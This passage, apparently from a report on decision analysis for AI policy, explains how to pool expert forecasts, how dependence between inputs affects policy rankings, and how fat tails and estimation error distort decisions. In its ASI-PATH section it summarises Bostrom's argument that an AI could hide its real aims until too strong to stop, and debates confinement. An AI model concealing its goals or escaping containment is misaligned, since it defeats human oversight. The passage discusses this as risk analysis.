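where c rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. For a yes-or-no event, this amounts to averaging the log odds. A very low probability from one forecaster has much more influence here than in a linear pool. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5, the linear pool with equal weights is about 0.25, while the logarithmic pool is about 0.03, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calculates. A forecaster who gives exactly zero rules the event out for everyone.

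Quantile averaging works on dates. If Qᵢ(u) is the date by which forecaster i gives AI a probability u of having arrived, then

Q(u) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(u).

The pooled median is therefore the average of the forecasters' medians, and the pooled 90th percentile is the average of their 90th percentiles.

The table applies the three methods to two hypothetical forecasters with equal weights. Both forecasts are normal distributions. One forecaster expects AI in 6 years, with a standard deviation of 2, and the other in 16 years, with a standard deviation of 4. The last column concerns the funder described at the start, whose slow programme ranks first if the probability of AI before year 8 is below 44 percent.

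| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Before year 3 | Before year 8 | After year 20 | Slow minus quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 6 | 2 | 6.7% | 84% | almost 0 | −7.1 |
| Late forecaster | 16 | 4 | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | +7.6 |
| Linear pool | 11 | 5.9 | 3.4% | 43% | 8% | +0.2 |
| Quantile average | 11 | 3 | 0.4% | 16% | 0.1% | +5.1 |
| Logarithmic pool | 8 | 2.5 | 2.4% | 50% | almost 0 | −1.0 |

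The quick programme ranks first under the logarithmic pool but not under the other two, although the forecasts and weights are the same. The linear pool keeps half of each forecaster's tail probability, so it gives an 8 percent chance that AI arrives after year 20. The quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool, but nearly all of its probability lies between the two forecasts, at dates that both forecasters consider rather unlikely. The logarithmic pool lies closer to the early forecast because that forecast is narrower. If the early forecast is narrow only because the forecaster is overconfident, the overconfidence gives it more influence on the result.

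### Arguments and evidence for each pool

Part of the case for the logarithmic pool is how it combines evidence from different experts. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and another under the second, and neither sees it. Each gives the bed they checked a probability of about 0.04 percent and divides the rest equally between the other two. Together, their searches point clearly to the third bed. The logarithmic pool gives that bed a probability of 94.6 percent, while the linear pool gives it only 49.98 percent.

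The logarithmic pool is also externally Bayesian, as *Combining probability distributions* (2015) notes. This means that when all the forecasters interpret a piece of news in the same way, the result is the same whether they update before the analyst pools their forecasts or the analyst pools first and then updates. Suppose two equally weighted forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and a report comes out that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The logarithmic pool rises to 0.8 in either order. The linear pool rises to 0.8 if the analyst pools first, but only to 0.72 if the forecasters update first. The second forecaster thought the report more likely, so it is evidence in that forecaster's favour. If the analyst shifts the weights in proportion, from 0.5 each to 0.32 and 0.68, the linear pool also gives 0.8 in either order.

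Results on real forecasts are mixed. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real data. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, finds no consensus on the best method. If every forecaster is well calibrated (for example, events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time), a linear pool of forecasts that disagree is too wide. If the forecasters are overconfident, the extra width helps. A comparison by Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) favoured quantile averaging, and Busetti (2017) found that it also beat logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases. But Baran and Lerch (2018) found no substantial difference between the linear pool and more elaborate nonlinear pools.

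Most of this evidence comes from quantities that forecasters predict repeatedly, such as inflation and the weather, whereas advanced AI will arrive only once. AI forecasters do show some sign of overconfidence, since the AI Futures Project had thought the acceleration in METR's data very unlikely. That favours the linear pool's extra width, though it is only one wrong forecast by one group.

*Forecast combinations* finds that simple averages, which weight all forecasters equally, repeatedly outperform sophisticated weights in practice, mainly because errors in estimating the weights cancel the benefit of giving better forecasters more weight. But equal weights can overcount shared information when forecasters use the same data and models. Under a formula that Robert Winkler published in 1981 for forecasts with normally distributed errors, five equally good forecasters whose errors have a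 correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Three members of one forecasting group who use the same model should therefore probably not get three times the weight of a single outsider.

### Weights from questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model bases the weights on a test. Experts answer a set of seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and they do not, by giving their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. Let pₖ be these shares, sₖ the shares that an expert's bins actually catch, and N the number of seed questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the test statistic as

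T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ).

The calibration score C is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. A second score, I, is higher for experts who give narrower distributions. Each expert's weight in the linear pool is proportional to C × I, or zero if C falls below a cut-off.

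C falls very quickly as more true values fall outside an expert's ranges. *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (Cooke, 2014) describes a panel on information security that answered ten seed questions. The best expert's 90 percent ranges contained nine of the ten true values, which gave a C of 0.314. The worst expert's ranges contained one, which gave a C of 0.00000005. Calleo found that 75 percent of the 453 experts in 45 published studies had a C below 0.05. When the analyst chooses the cut-off that maximises the pool's score, one or two experts typically get nearly all the weight.

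The choice of weights can greatly change the tails of the combined forecast. Cooke reports a 2012 survey of twelve experts on how much the Greenland ice sheet will add to sea level by 2100. The experts' 95th percentiles ranged from 15 to 120 centimetres. The 95th percentile of the combined forecast was about 80 centimetres with equal weights and about 30 with performance weights. A planner who builds sea walls to the 95th percentile would build much higher walls using equal weights.

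Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the test used the same questions and scoring formula that had set the weights. A fairer test by Eggstaff and colleagues, which Cooke summarises, set the weights on some of the seed questions and scored them on the rest. Performance weights won in 45 of 62 studies. That test still used Cooke's scoring formula, and a different test on 40 studies found no significant difference. In Calleo's simulations, performance weights without a cut-off clearly beat equal weights on new questions, by a measure that doesn't come from Cooke's method. With the optimised cut-off, they gained little or nothing.

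It is unclear how to apply this to AI timelines. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of existential risk estimates, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) consider testing experts on near-term AI milestones but see no obvious way to tell how success at short-term predictions relates to success at long-term ones. Calleo's work raises another difficulty. The chi-squared test assumes that the seed questions are independent, but in three studies that asked about the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Using next year's scores on twenty AI benchmarks as seed questions would probably cause the same problem, because a single unexpected advance could push most of the scores above every expert's 95th percentile, and the test would count each of those scores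 as a separate error.

### What separate forecasts leave open

Pooling forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed separately doesn't produce a joint distribution. Suppose policy X has a value of 10 if timelines are short and takeoff is fast, and 0 otherwise, while policy Y has a value of 3 in every case. Short timelines and fast takeoff each have a probability of 0.5. X's expected value is 10 times the probability that both happen, which the two separate probabilities don't determine.

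If s is the probability of short timelines, f the probability of fast takeoff, and j the probability of both, then

max(0, s + f − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(s, f).

The upper limit holds because the probability that both events happen, j, cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one. The lower limit holds because the probability that at least one happens, s + f − j, cannot exceed 1. Here j can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and the ranking reverses at 0.3.

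| How the inputs go together | Probability of both | Probability of fast takeoff given short timelines | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Break-even | 0.30 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Always together | 0.50 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

A modeller who draws the two inputs separately assumes, perhaps without noticing, that they are independent, and will recommend Y. But X ranks first if the inputs are even weakly linked, with short timelines raising the chance of fast takeoff from 0.5 to just over 0.6.

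The range widens with more conditions. Cooke's example is a climate change report in which the US National Research Council expressed high confidence, meaning at least 8 chances in 10, in most or all of six statements. If each statement has a probability of exactly 0.8, the probability that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

Dependence doesn't affect every ranking. If a policy pays 6 for short timelines and 4 for fast takeoff, and simply adds the two when both happen, it is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 for every possible j. Dependence matters when the benefit of a policy in one condition hinges on the other. With s and f fixed, the rate at which the expected-value gap changes with j is

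D(short, fast) − D(short, slow) − D(medium, fast) + D(medium, slow),

where D is again one policy's payoff minus the other's. For X against Y this is 7 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 10. If the sum is zero, the analyst can leave the dependence unknown.

### Reasons to expect short timelines and fast takeoff together

Forethought gives two reasons why later timelines probably mean slower takeoff. One is that AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip production. These feedback loops run at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the faster ones earlier. Rapid software improvement is likely to drive the takeoff if AI research is fully automated soon, while chip production, which takes longer to expand, is likely to play a larger part if full automation comes late.

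The other reason is a common cause. If each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow to achieve, AI will take longer to reach human level and will also improve more slowly afterwards. Whether this favours X depends on how strong the common cause is. Suppose improvements are equally likely to be easy or hard, and that timelines and takeoff speed are independent in each case. If short timelines and fast takeoff each have a probability of 0.8 when improvements are easy and 0.2 when they are hard, the probability of both is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, and X ranks higher. With 0.7 and 0.3, it is (0.49 + 0.09)/2 = 0.29, and Y ranks slightly higher. Forethought's argument supports a positive link but doesn't establish its strength, so it isn't enough to rank these two policies.

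Some mechanisms would work in the opposite direction. For example, AI might arrive late because researchers lack one crucial idea while chip factories keep expanding. Once somebody has the idea, a huge stock of computing power would be available to use on it, and takeoff could be fast. An analyst who accepts both this mechanism and Forethought's reasons should expect a weaker link between arrival date and takeoff speed than those reasons alone imply.

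### Copulas and conditional questions

For inputs that can take many values, such as an arrival date and the length of takeoff in years, analysts often describe dependence with a copula. A copula is a joint distribution of percentile ranks. If F is the cumulative distribution of one input and G that of the other, the joint cumulative distribution is

H(t, v) = C(F(t), G(v)),

where C is the copula. The analyst can therefore keep each pooled forecast as it is and choose the dependence separately.

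The normal copula is a common choice. The computer draws two normally distributed numbers with correlation ρ, converts each into its percentile, and looks up the arrival date at one percentile and the takeoff length at the other. If "short" and "fast" mean below the median, the probability of both is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). X and Y have equal expected value at a correlation of about 0.31. At 0.5, the joint probability is one third and X has the higher expected value.

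Two copulas can agree in the middle of the range and differ greatly in the tails. For example, one copula gives both inputs the same percentile in a third of the draws and independent percentiles in the rest. Like the normal copula, it gives a probability of one third that both inputs are below their medians. But the probability that both are in their lowest 1 percent is 0.34 percent, against 0.13 percent for the normal copula. A policy aimed at the earliest and fastest scenarios would therefore be worth more than two and a half times as much as under the normal copula. Cooke recalls that the normal copula failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis, after which financial mathematicians began working on dependence in the tails.

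Few forecasters have an opinion about a correlation coefficient, so it is easier to ask them conditional questions. The analyst first asks for the probability of short timelines, then for the probability of fast takeoff if timelines are short and if they are not. If a forecaster answers 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, the probability of both short timelines and fast takeoff is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the overall probability of fast takeoff is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the same forecaster has separately given 0.4 as the overall probability of fast takeoff, the answers are inconsistent, and the analyst should ask for a revision before running the model. For continuous inputs, the analyst can divide the arrival dates into three or four periods and ask for a takeoff distribution in each.

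The number of probabilities to estimate grows fast with the number of inputs. Six yes-or-no inputs have 64 possible combinations, so a full joint distribution takes 63 separate probabilities. A Bayesian network reduces this number by drawing arrows only between inputs that affect each other directly and using conditional probabilities for those links. Beard and colleagues rate such networks above fault trees, which break a failure down into separate component events, because they handle dependence better. But the networks also require more expertise, and when there is little evidence, the results can depend heavily on the modeller's own prior probabilities. Cooke notes that experts in nuclear safety began estimating dependence in earnest about twenty years before he wrote, but that the practice had spread little since.

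### How pooling by input can overturn a unanimous ranking

The order of the steps matters even when every forecaster supplies a complete joint distribution. Suppose Y is now worth 2 instead of 3. One expert gives short timelines a probability of 0.9 and fast takeoff 0.1, and the other reverses these probabilities. Both experts treat the two events as independent, so each puts the probability of both occurring at 0.09, values X at 0.9 and prefers Y.

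| Distribution | Short timelines | Fast takeoff | Both | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Linear pool of each input, then multiplied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Linear pool of the joint distributions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Logarithmic pool of the joint distributions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2 |

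An analyst who averages the experts' timelines, averages their takeoff forecasts and then multiplies the two averages will recommend X, which both experts reject. A linear pool of their joint distributions never recommends a policy they both reject, because its expected-value gap is a weighted average of the experts' gaps, which are both negative.

A logarithmic pool also reverses the ranking here, even when it combines whole joint distributions. It gives all four combinations of inputs a probability of 0.25, although both experts put the probability of short timelines with fast takeoff at 0.09. According to a theorem by Dietrich and List, cited in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), only a linear pool both keeps any probability on which all the experts agree and calculates the pooled probability of each event from the experts' probabilities for that event alone.

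Medians can cause a similar problem. Beard and colleagues warn that combining a group's median probability of superintelligence with its median probability that superintelligence would cause human extinction can give a substantially different result from the group's median probability of extinction from superintelligence. If a third expert in the example above gives 0.5 for each input, the median for each input is 0.5, and multiplying the medians gives 0.25. The three experts' own joint probabilities are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, with a median of 0.09.

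The linear pool makes timelines and takeoff speed dependent, even though both experts regard them as independent. In their pool, the probability of fast takeoff drops from 0.5 to 0.18 if timelines turn out to be short. This makes sense if the question is which expert to trust, because short timelines would be evidence for the first expert, who thinks fast takeoff is unlikely.

Keeping the unanimous ranking makes less sense if the experts know about different things. Suppose the first expert specialises in timelines and the second in takeoff, and each is guessing about the other's subject. An analyst who relies on each expert within their own field gets 0.9 for both inputs, a joint probability of 0.81, and a value for X of 8.1. Both experts prefer Y only because each has made a poor guess, and both would probably change their minds if they talked. If their specialisms were swapped, the same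 reasoning would give X a value of 0.1. The analyst therefore needs to know why the experts gave their answers before keeping or overturning a unanimous ranking.

### When experts also differ in values

Researchers in group Bayesian choice study when a group can act as though it had a single probability distribution and a single scale of values. If all the members share the same values, a linear pool (a weighted average) of their joint distributions preserves every unanimous preference. If they share the same probabilities but not the same values, averaging their values also preserves unanimous preferences. When they differ on both, averaging can violate a unanimous preference even with only one uncertain event.

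Suppose a subsidy costs 1 unit and will lead to either rapid or gradual automation. One adviser gives rapid automation a probability of 0.9, and values it at +10 and gradual automation at −10. She expects a net value of 9 − 1 − 1 = 7 from the subsidy. Another gives rapid automation a probability of 0.1, and values it at −10 and gradual automation at +10. He also expects 7, so both want the subsidy. But averaging their probabilities gives 0.5, and averaging their values gives zero for either outcome. With those averages, the subsidy has an expected value of −1 and would be rejected.

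Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The advisers support the subsidy because they expect opposite results, and at least one of them will be disappointed, so it is far from obvious that a government should follow their shared preference. One proposal is to require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the underlying probabilities. Another is to average the two expected values of 7, which keeps the subsidy, but then the decision isn't based on any single set of probabilities and values. For an AI policy, the analyst should at least ask for experts' probabilities and values separately, because two experts could support the same law based on a shared forecast or on opposite ones.

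### Two experts on superintelligence risk

Research on AI risk has mostly used simple methods. Every source on AI in Beard and colleagues' 2020 review relied at least partly on subjective opinion, and most surveys in the field reported the median answer. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, went further by modeling a disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Their model, ASI-PATH, is a fault tree in which a catastrophe requires six conditions to hold at the same time, and its probability is the product of the six conditions' probabilities. Baum and colleagues set three of these probabilities to 1 for convenience and used the other three to represent the dispute.

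Bostrom argues that a moderately intelligent AI could hide its real aims until it was too strong to stop. Goertzel expects such an AI to give itself away first, which would make containment easier. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI values that people would endorse, and about whether an AI with bad values would keep them or drift towards better ones. The table shows the numbers Baum and colleagues assigned to the two positions and the weights they gave Bostrom's, with the remaining weight going to Goertzel's.

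| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe (product) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 for the pool |

With equal weights, the pooled risk is 0.26. Baum and colleagues pooled each condition separately and then multiplied the results. Averaging the two experts' final risks would give about 0.31. That figure is higher because Bostrom's estimates are higher for all three conditions, and averaging final risks multiplies his high estimates by each other, while pooling by condition first mixes each one with the other expert's lower estimate. In the example with X and Y, pooling by input raised the joint probability because the experts' high numbers fell on different inputs.

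The lower figure may be right. Baum and colleagues weight each argument by how plausible they find it, and they side with Goertzel on containment and with Bostrom on whether an AI would keep its values. If learning that one argument is correct would not change their confidence in the others, multiplying the pooled numbers is right. The higher figure suits someone who thinks that either Goertzel or Bostrom is right about everything.

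Baum and colleagues stress that they made these estimates with little effort, that some could be off by orders of magnitude, and that Bostrom and Goertzel could both be wrong. Neither man supplied the numbers, so the fivefold difference between them comes partly from the modellers' own judgments.

Baum and colleagues also discuss a policy on which the two men disagree, confining an AI by restricting its exchange of information with the outside world. Confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also make it harder for the AI to learn human values. The paper doesn't estimate the size of either effect. Suppose that confinement lowers the probability that containment fails by 0.05 and raises the probability that the AI fails to learn human values by 0.05. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 51.3 to 49.6 percent on Bostrom's numbers and rises from 10.0 to 10.1 percent on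 Goertzel's. These results match the two men's views, since Bostrom has favoured strict isolation and Goertzel an open project. Under equal-weight pooling, confinement lowers the risk whether the analyst pools the conditions or the final risks. The pooled result hides the disagreement over whether confinement helps, but acting on it would do little harm if Goertzel's numbers are right. Confinement would then add about an eighth of a percentage point to the risk, whereas it would remove 1.7 points if Bostrom's are right.

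### One pooled distribution or several

Cooke uses the Greenland forecasts to argue for pooling. A planner who is 95 percent sure that the ice sheet will add less than 15 centimetres to sea level should act differently from one who sees a 5 percent chance of more than 120 centimetres. With only the twelve separate forecasts, officials could choose whichever expert suited them. In Cooke's approach, the experts agree on how to combine the forecasts before anyone knows the result, which makes it harder to reject the result merely because it is unwelcome. He accepts that pooling is unnecessary if the separate forecasts are enough to settle the decision.

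He also reports the opposing view of Granger Morgan and colleagues, that decision makers need to know the range of expert opinion. Any set of weights needs a justification, and no test of past performance can yet provide a good one for AI timelines. A single distribution also doesn't show whether ten experts were all unsure or were confident and contradicted each other. If they were all unsure, more discussion among them may achieve little, but if they contradicted each other, somebody can examine their reasons.

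With a linear pool of joint distributions, the analyst can publish both the pooled gap and each forecaster's own gap. She runs the model once for each forecaster, and the weighted average of the resulting gaps is exactly the pooled gap. Readers who prefer other weights can recalculate the average, and those who would rather keep the distributions separate when choosing a policy can use the individual gaps. For the early and late forecasters above, she would publish −7.1 and +7.6 as well as the pooled +0.2. The pooled figure alone would suggest that the choice hardly matters, although both forecasters think it matters a great deal.

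## Rare extreme outcomes, estimation error and model error

Forecasters who agree on the middle of a distribution can still rank policies differently, or agree on the wrong ranking. Suppose one policy would prevent a loss of 10,000 units and the alternative brings a sure benefit of 5 units. If the loss has a probability of 0.001, preventing it is worth 10 units and the first policy ranks higher. If the probability is 0.0001, preventing it is worth 1 unit and the first policy ranks lower. The break-even probability is 0.0005.

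When forecasters supply only 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, a probability this small depends on which curve the analyst fits to them. Suppose the loss occurs if a quantity is at least 3.7 standard deviations above its median. A normal curve through the three percentiles gives this a probability of about 0.0001. A Student t curve with ten degrees of freedom can pass through the same three points and looks almost the same on a chart, but its heavier tails give a probability of about 0.0013. Preventing the loss is therefore worth 1 under the normal curve and 13 under the t curve.

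Pooling the forecasts doesn't settle the policy's expected value, because the result depends on the pooling method. If one forecaster gives a probability of 0.001 and another gives 0.0001, the policy is worth 5.5 under an equal-weight linear pool and about 3 under a logarithmic one. A track record would help little, because it would take thousands of comparable cases to show which forecaster was right.

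### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that tails like these could dominate climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he calls a tail fat if its probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme. By this definition, a normal distribution has thin tails.

His model compares the present with a time about two centuries ahead. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, as a multiple of present consumption, and let η measure aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η), so with η = 2 it is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. Weitzman calculates how much present consumption society would give up for one sure extra unit in the future:

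E[M] = β E[C^(−η)] = β E[e^(−ηY)],

where Y is the natural logarithm of C and β discounts the future. If Y is normally distributed with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the answer is finite: β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

In practice nobody knows s, so an observer must infer it from a limited number of past observations. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student t. As Y falls, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, but the probability of such a low Y shrinks only as a power of its distance from the mean, so E[M] is infinite. More observations bring the middle of the t distribution closer to normal, but no finite number of them makes the far tail thin.

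To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, below which people die. He derives it from λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 100, roughly the value economists use for one person's life relative to yearly consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of present consumption. His dismal theorem is that E[M] grows without limit as λ rises.

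In one of his examples, how much consumption society should give up to avoid a catastrophe depends heavily on λ. Society faces a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, and λ is 1,000. With η = 2, utility is 1 + λ − 1/C, which is 1,000 at present consumption (C = 1) and zero at death, so the risk lowers expected utility to 995. A sure consumption of one sixth of the present level also gives 1,001 − 6 = 995, so society should be willing to give up about 83 percent of its consumption to remove the risk. The same calculation gives 33 percent for a λ of 100 and 98 percent for a λ of 10,000. Weitzman thinks that we can at best hope to know λ to within a factor of ten.

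### The published distributions for climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average surface temperature from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) thought it likely to be between 2 and 4.5 °C. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, compare the published probability distributions. Most have much of their probability in the IPCC's range, and they differ mainly in the upper tail. The chart in their 2013 working paper has twenty curves, and at least three studies contribute two curves that differ only in the prior, the distribution the researchers assumed before looking at the data.

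A standard formula shows why the upper tail of climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, is so hard to estimate. Without feedbacks, that warming would be about 1.2 °C. With a total feedback of g, it is 1.2/(1 − g). Weitzman cites an estimate that gases released by warming soils and permafrost would add 0.067 to g. This would raise a sensitivity of 3 °C to 3.6 °C, but a sensitivity of 10 °C to 22.6 °C. Scientists could therefore agree closely about the middle of the distribution and still disagree widely about the tail.

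Weitzman derived a 5 percent chance of more than 7 °C of warming from 22 studies cited by the IPCC. After allowing for the extra gases, he settled on a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C. He calls these figures wildly uncertain. His 7 °C is the average of the studies' 95th percentiles. Nordhaus objects to this method in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He imagines estimating the same mean from a sample of 10 observations and from another of 10,000. If the observations have a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of 0, the 95th percentile of the estimate is about 0.52 for the small sample and 0.016 for the large one. Averaging the two percentiles gives 0.27, but combining the data gives 0.016.

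Nordhaus is right that averaging percentiles ignores the extra information gained by combining independent studies. But Heal and Millner point out that the climate studies are not independent, since their models share features and use related data, and nobody can objectively measure the overlap. The true tail probably lies in the wide range between what the two methods imply.

The disagreement affected policy advice. According to Nordhaus, most earlier analyses recommended modest emissions cuts at first and tighter ones later. Weitzman's tail was a reason for more caution, though he admitted he could not say how much more. He also wanted serious research on geoengineering as an emergency measure. Chambers and Melkonyan (2017), in *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change*, used a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. In their simulation, one decision rule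 favoured immediate action and another favoured business as usual, even though they assumed that everyone agreed on the set, the discount rate and the attitude to risk.

### Replies to Weitzman

The most direct reply is that no outcome should count as infinitely bad. In Nordhaus's example, society could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original utility function, it should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰. Pindyck (2011) argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that bounding marginal utility removes the infinity, and that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

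In an invented example, one forecast gives a 1 percent chance of losing 100 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing 10,000. Another gives a 3 percent chance of losing 100 and no chance of anything worse. The expected losses are 11 and 3. If no loss can count for more than 500, the expected losses become 1.5 and 3, so the forecast without the extreme outcome now justifies more spending.

Weitzman anticipated this reply. He accepts that a bound makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the bound, as the range from 33 to 98 percent illustrates. Bounding the temperature has a similar limitation. Nordhaus argues from ice-core records that climate sensitivity is below about 12 °C, which by his account rules out the infinite result. Weitzman answers that the damage at such temperatures is so uncertain that it remains practically unbounded.

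Nordhaus also questions whether the tail is fat enough to make expected utility infinitely negative. If consumption follows a power law, that happens only when η exceeds 1 plus the exponent of the tail. Weitzman's model instead gives the logarithm of consumption a fat tail, which makes extremely low consumption much more likely. Nordhaus estimated the power-law exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was 4.2 for all large declines and 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent, so η would have to exceed 5.2 or 3.4, compared with the 2 that Weitzman uses.

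This is some evidence against the infinite result, but it is weak for the worst cases. The 2.4 estimate has a standard error of 0.75, and Nordhaus says that overlapping periods make his standard errors too small. Even if the 0.75 is correct, the 95 percent interval extends down to about 0.9, which would put the threshold just below 2. The data also come from countries that collapsed while the rest of the world kept functioning, so they may be weak evidence about a global disaster.

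For ranking policies, Nordhaus's most useful point is that the dismal theorem doesn't include any policies. An asteroid too large for any defence does the same harm under every policy, so its probability doesn't affect the choice. The expected difference in value between two policies may be finite even when each policy's expected value is infinitely negative, provided the analyst calculates the difference in each possible future before averaging. This doesn't help with a policy that makes the catastrophe less likely, like the one that prevents the loss of 10,000, because the policies then differ most in the tail.

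The weight given to an extreme loss also depends on when it occurs. The abstract in *Climate change fat tails*, for a paper co-written with Gerard Roe, notes the ocean's enormous thermal inertia and the long time that very high warming takes to develop. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, a loss 200 years away counts for about 2 percent of its full size, and a loss 500 years away for less than a hundredth of 1 percent. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

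These ideas plausibly apply to AI. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, though his intuition in 2009 was that climate change was the greater worry. He was less concerned about asteroids because known orbits and past collisions limit the probability of an impact, whereas forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record.

Nordhaus also describes a practical check, using building rules near an earthquake fault. An analyst first ignores earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years and finds that houses should stand 100 metres from the fault. She then repeats the analysis with cut-offs of 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the recommended distance soon stabilises, she can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 and then 1,000, the recommendation depends heavily on which cut-off she chooses. An AI-policy analyst can run the same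 check on the gap in expected value between policies.

### Slow convergence of simulated averages

A simulation may miss a rare extreme outcome even when everyone agrees on its probability and size. If the loss of 10,000 has a probability of 0.001, preventing it is worth 10, which beats the sure 5. A simulation with 1,000 draws will contain one such loss on average, but 37 percent of simulations will contain none. Those simulations put the policy's value at zero and rank it second. With 10,000 draws, about 3 percent of simulations still get the ranking wrong. Testing both policies on the same draws doesn't help here, because the alternative is worth 5 in every future and so there is no shared variation to cancel out.

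Convergence is slower still with a heavy-tailed loss. Suppose the probability of a loss greater than x is x^(−1.2), for every x above 1. The average loss is 6, but the variance is infinite. Halving the error of a simulated average normally takes four times as many draws, but here it takes about 64 times as many. About 22 percent of the true average comes from losses so extreme that a simulation of 10,000 draws contains only one of them on average. Most simulations therefore come out too low, while a few come out far too high. If the exponent were 1 or less, the true average would be infinite and the simulated one would never converge.

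Weitzman recommends oversampling the worst scenarios. In the simple example, the analyst can make the loss occur in half the draws and give each of those draws a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, to correct for the oversampling. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of the policy's estimated value falls from 10 to about 0.3. Weitzman also thinks that climate simulations should include losses of 99 percent of consumption or more, because a model that stops at milder losses will give the wrong average however many draws it uses. Oversampling reduces only the simulation error, so the analyst must still decide whether the probability of the loss is 0.001 or 0.0001.

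### The optimizer's curse

A different error arises when an analyst compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option's value tends to fall below its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

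The table gives results from Smith and Winkler's correction of 2007 for three options whose true values are evenly spaced.

| Spacing, in standard deviations of the error | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, and then the choice between them doesn't matter. So an inflated estimate doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. The inflation does matter when someone compares the top-ranked option with one of known value, such as keeping the money.

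Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which here describes how good such options usually are. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate x has an error with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (x − m).

The noisier the estimate, the closer it moves to m. If all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, they shrink toward m in the same proportion and keep their order. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. The next table uses a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.

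| Policy | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Well studied | 8 | 2 | 0.86 | 6.9 |

The speculative policy drops from first place to second. It still has about a 16 percent chance of being the better of the two.

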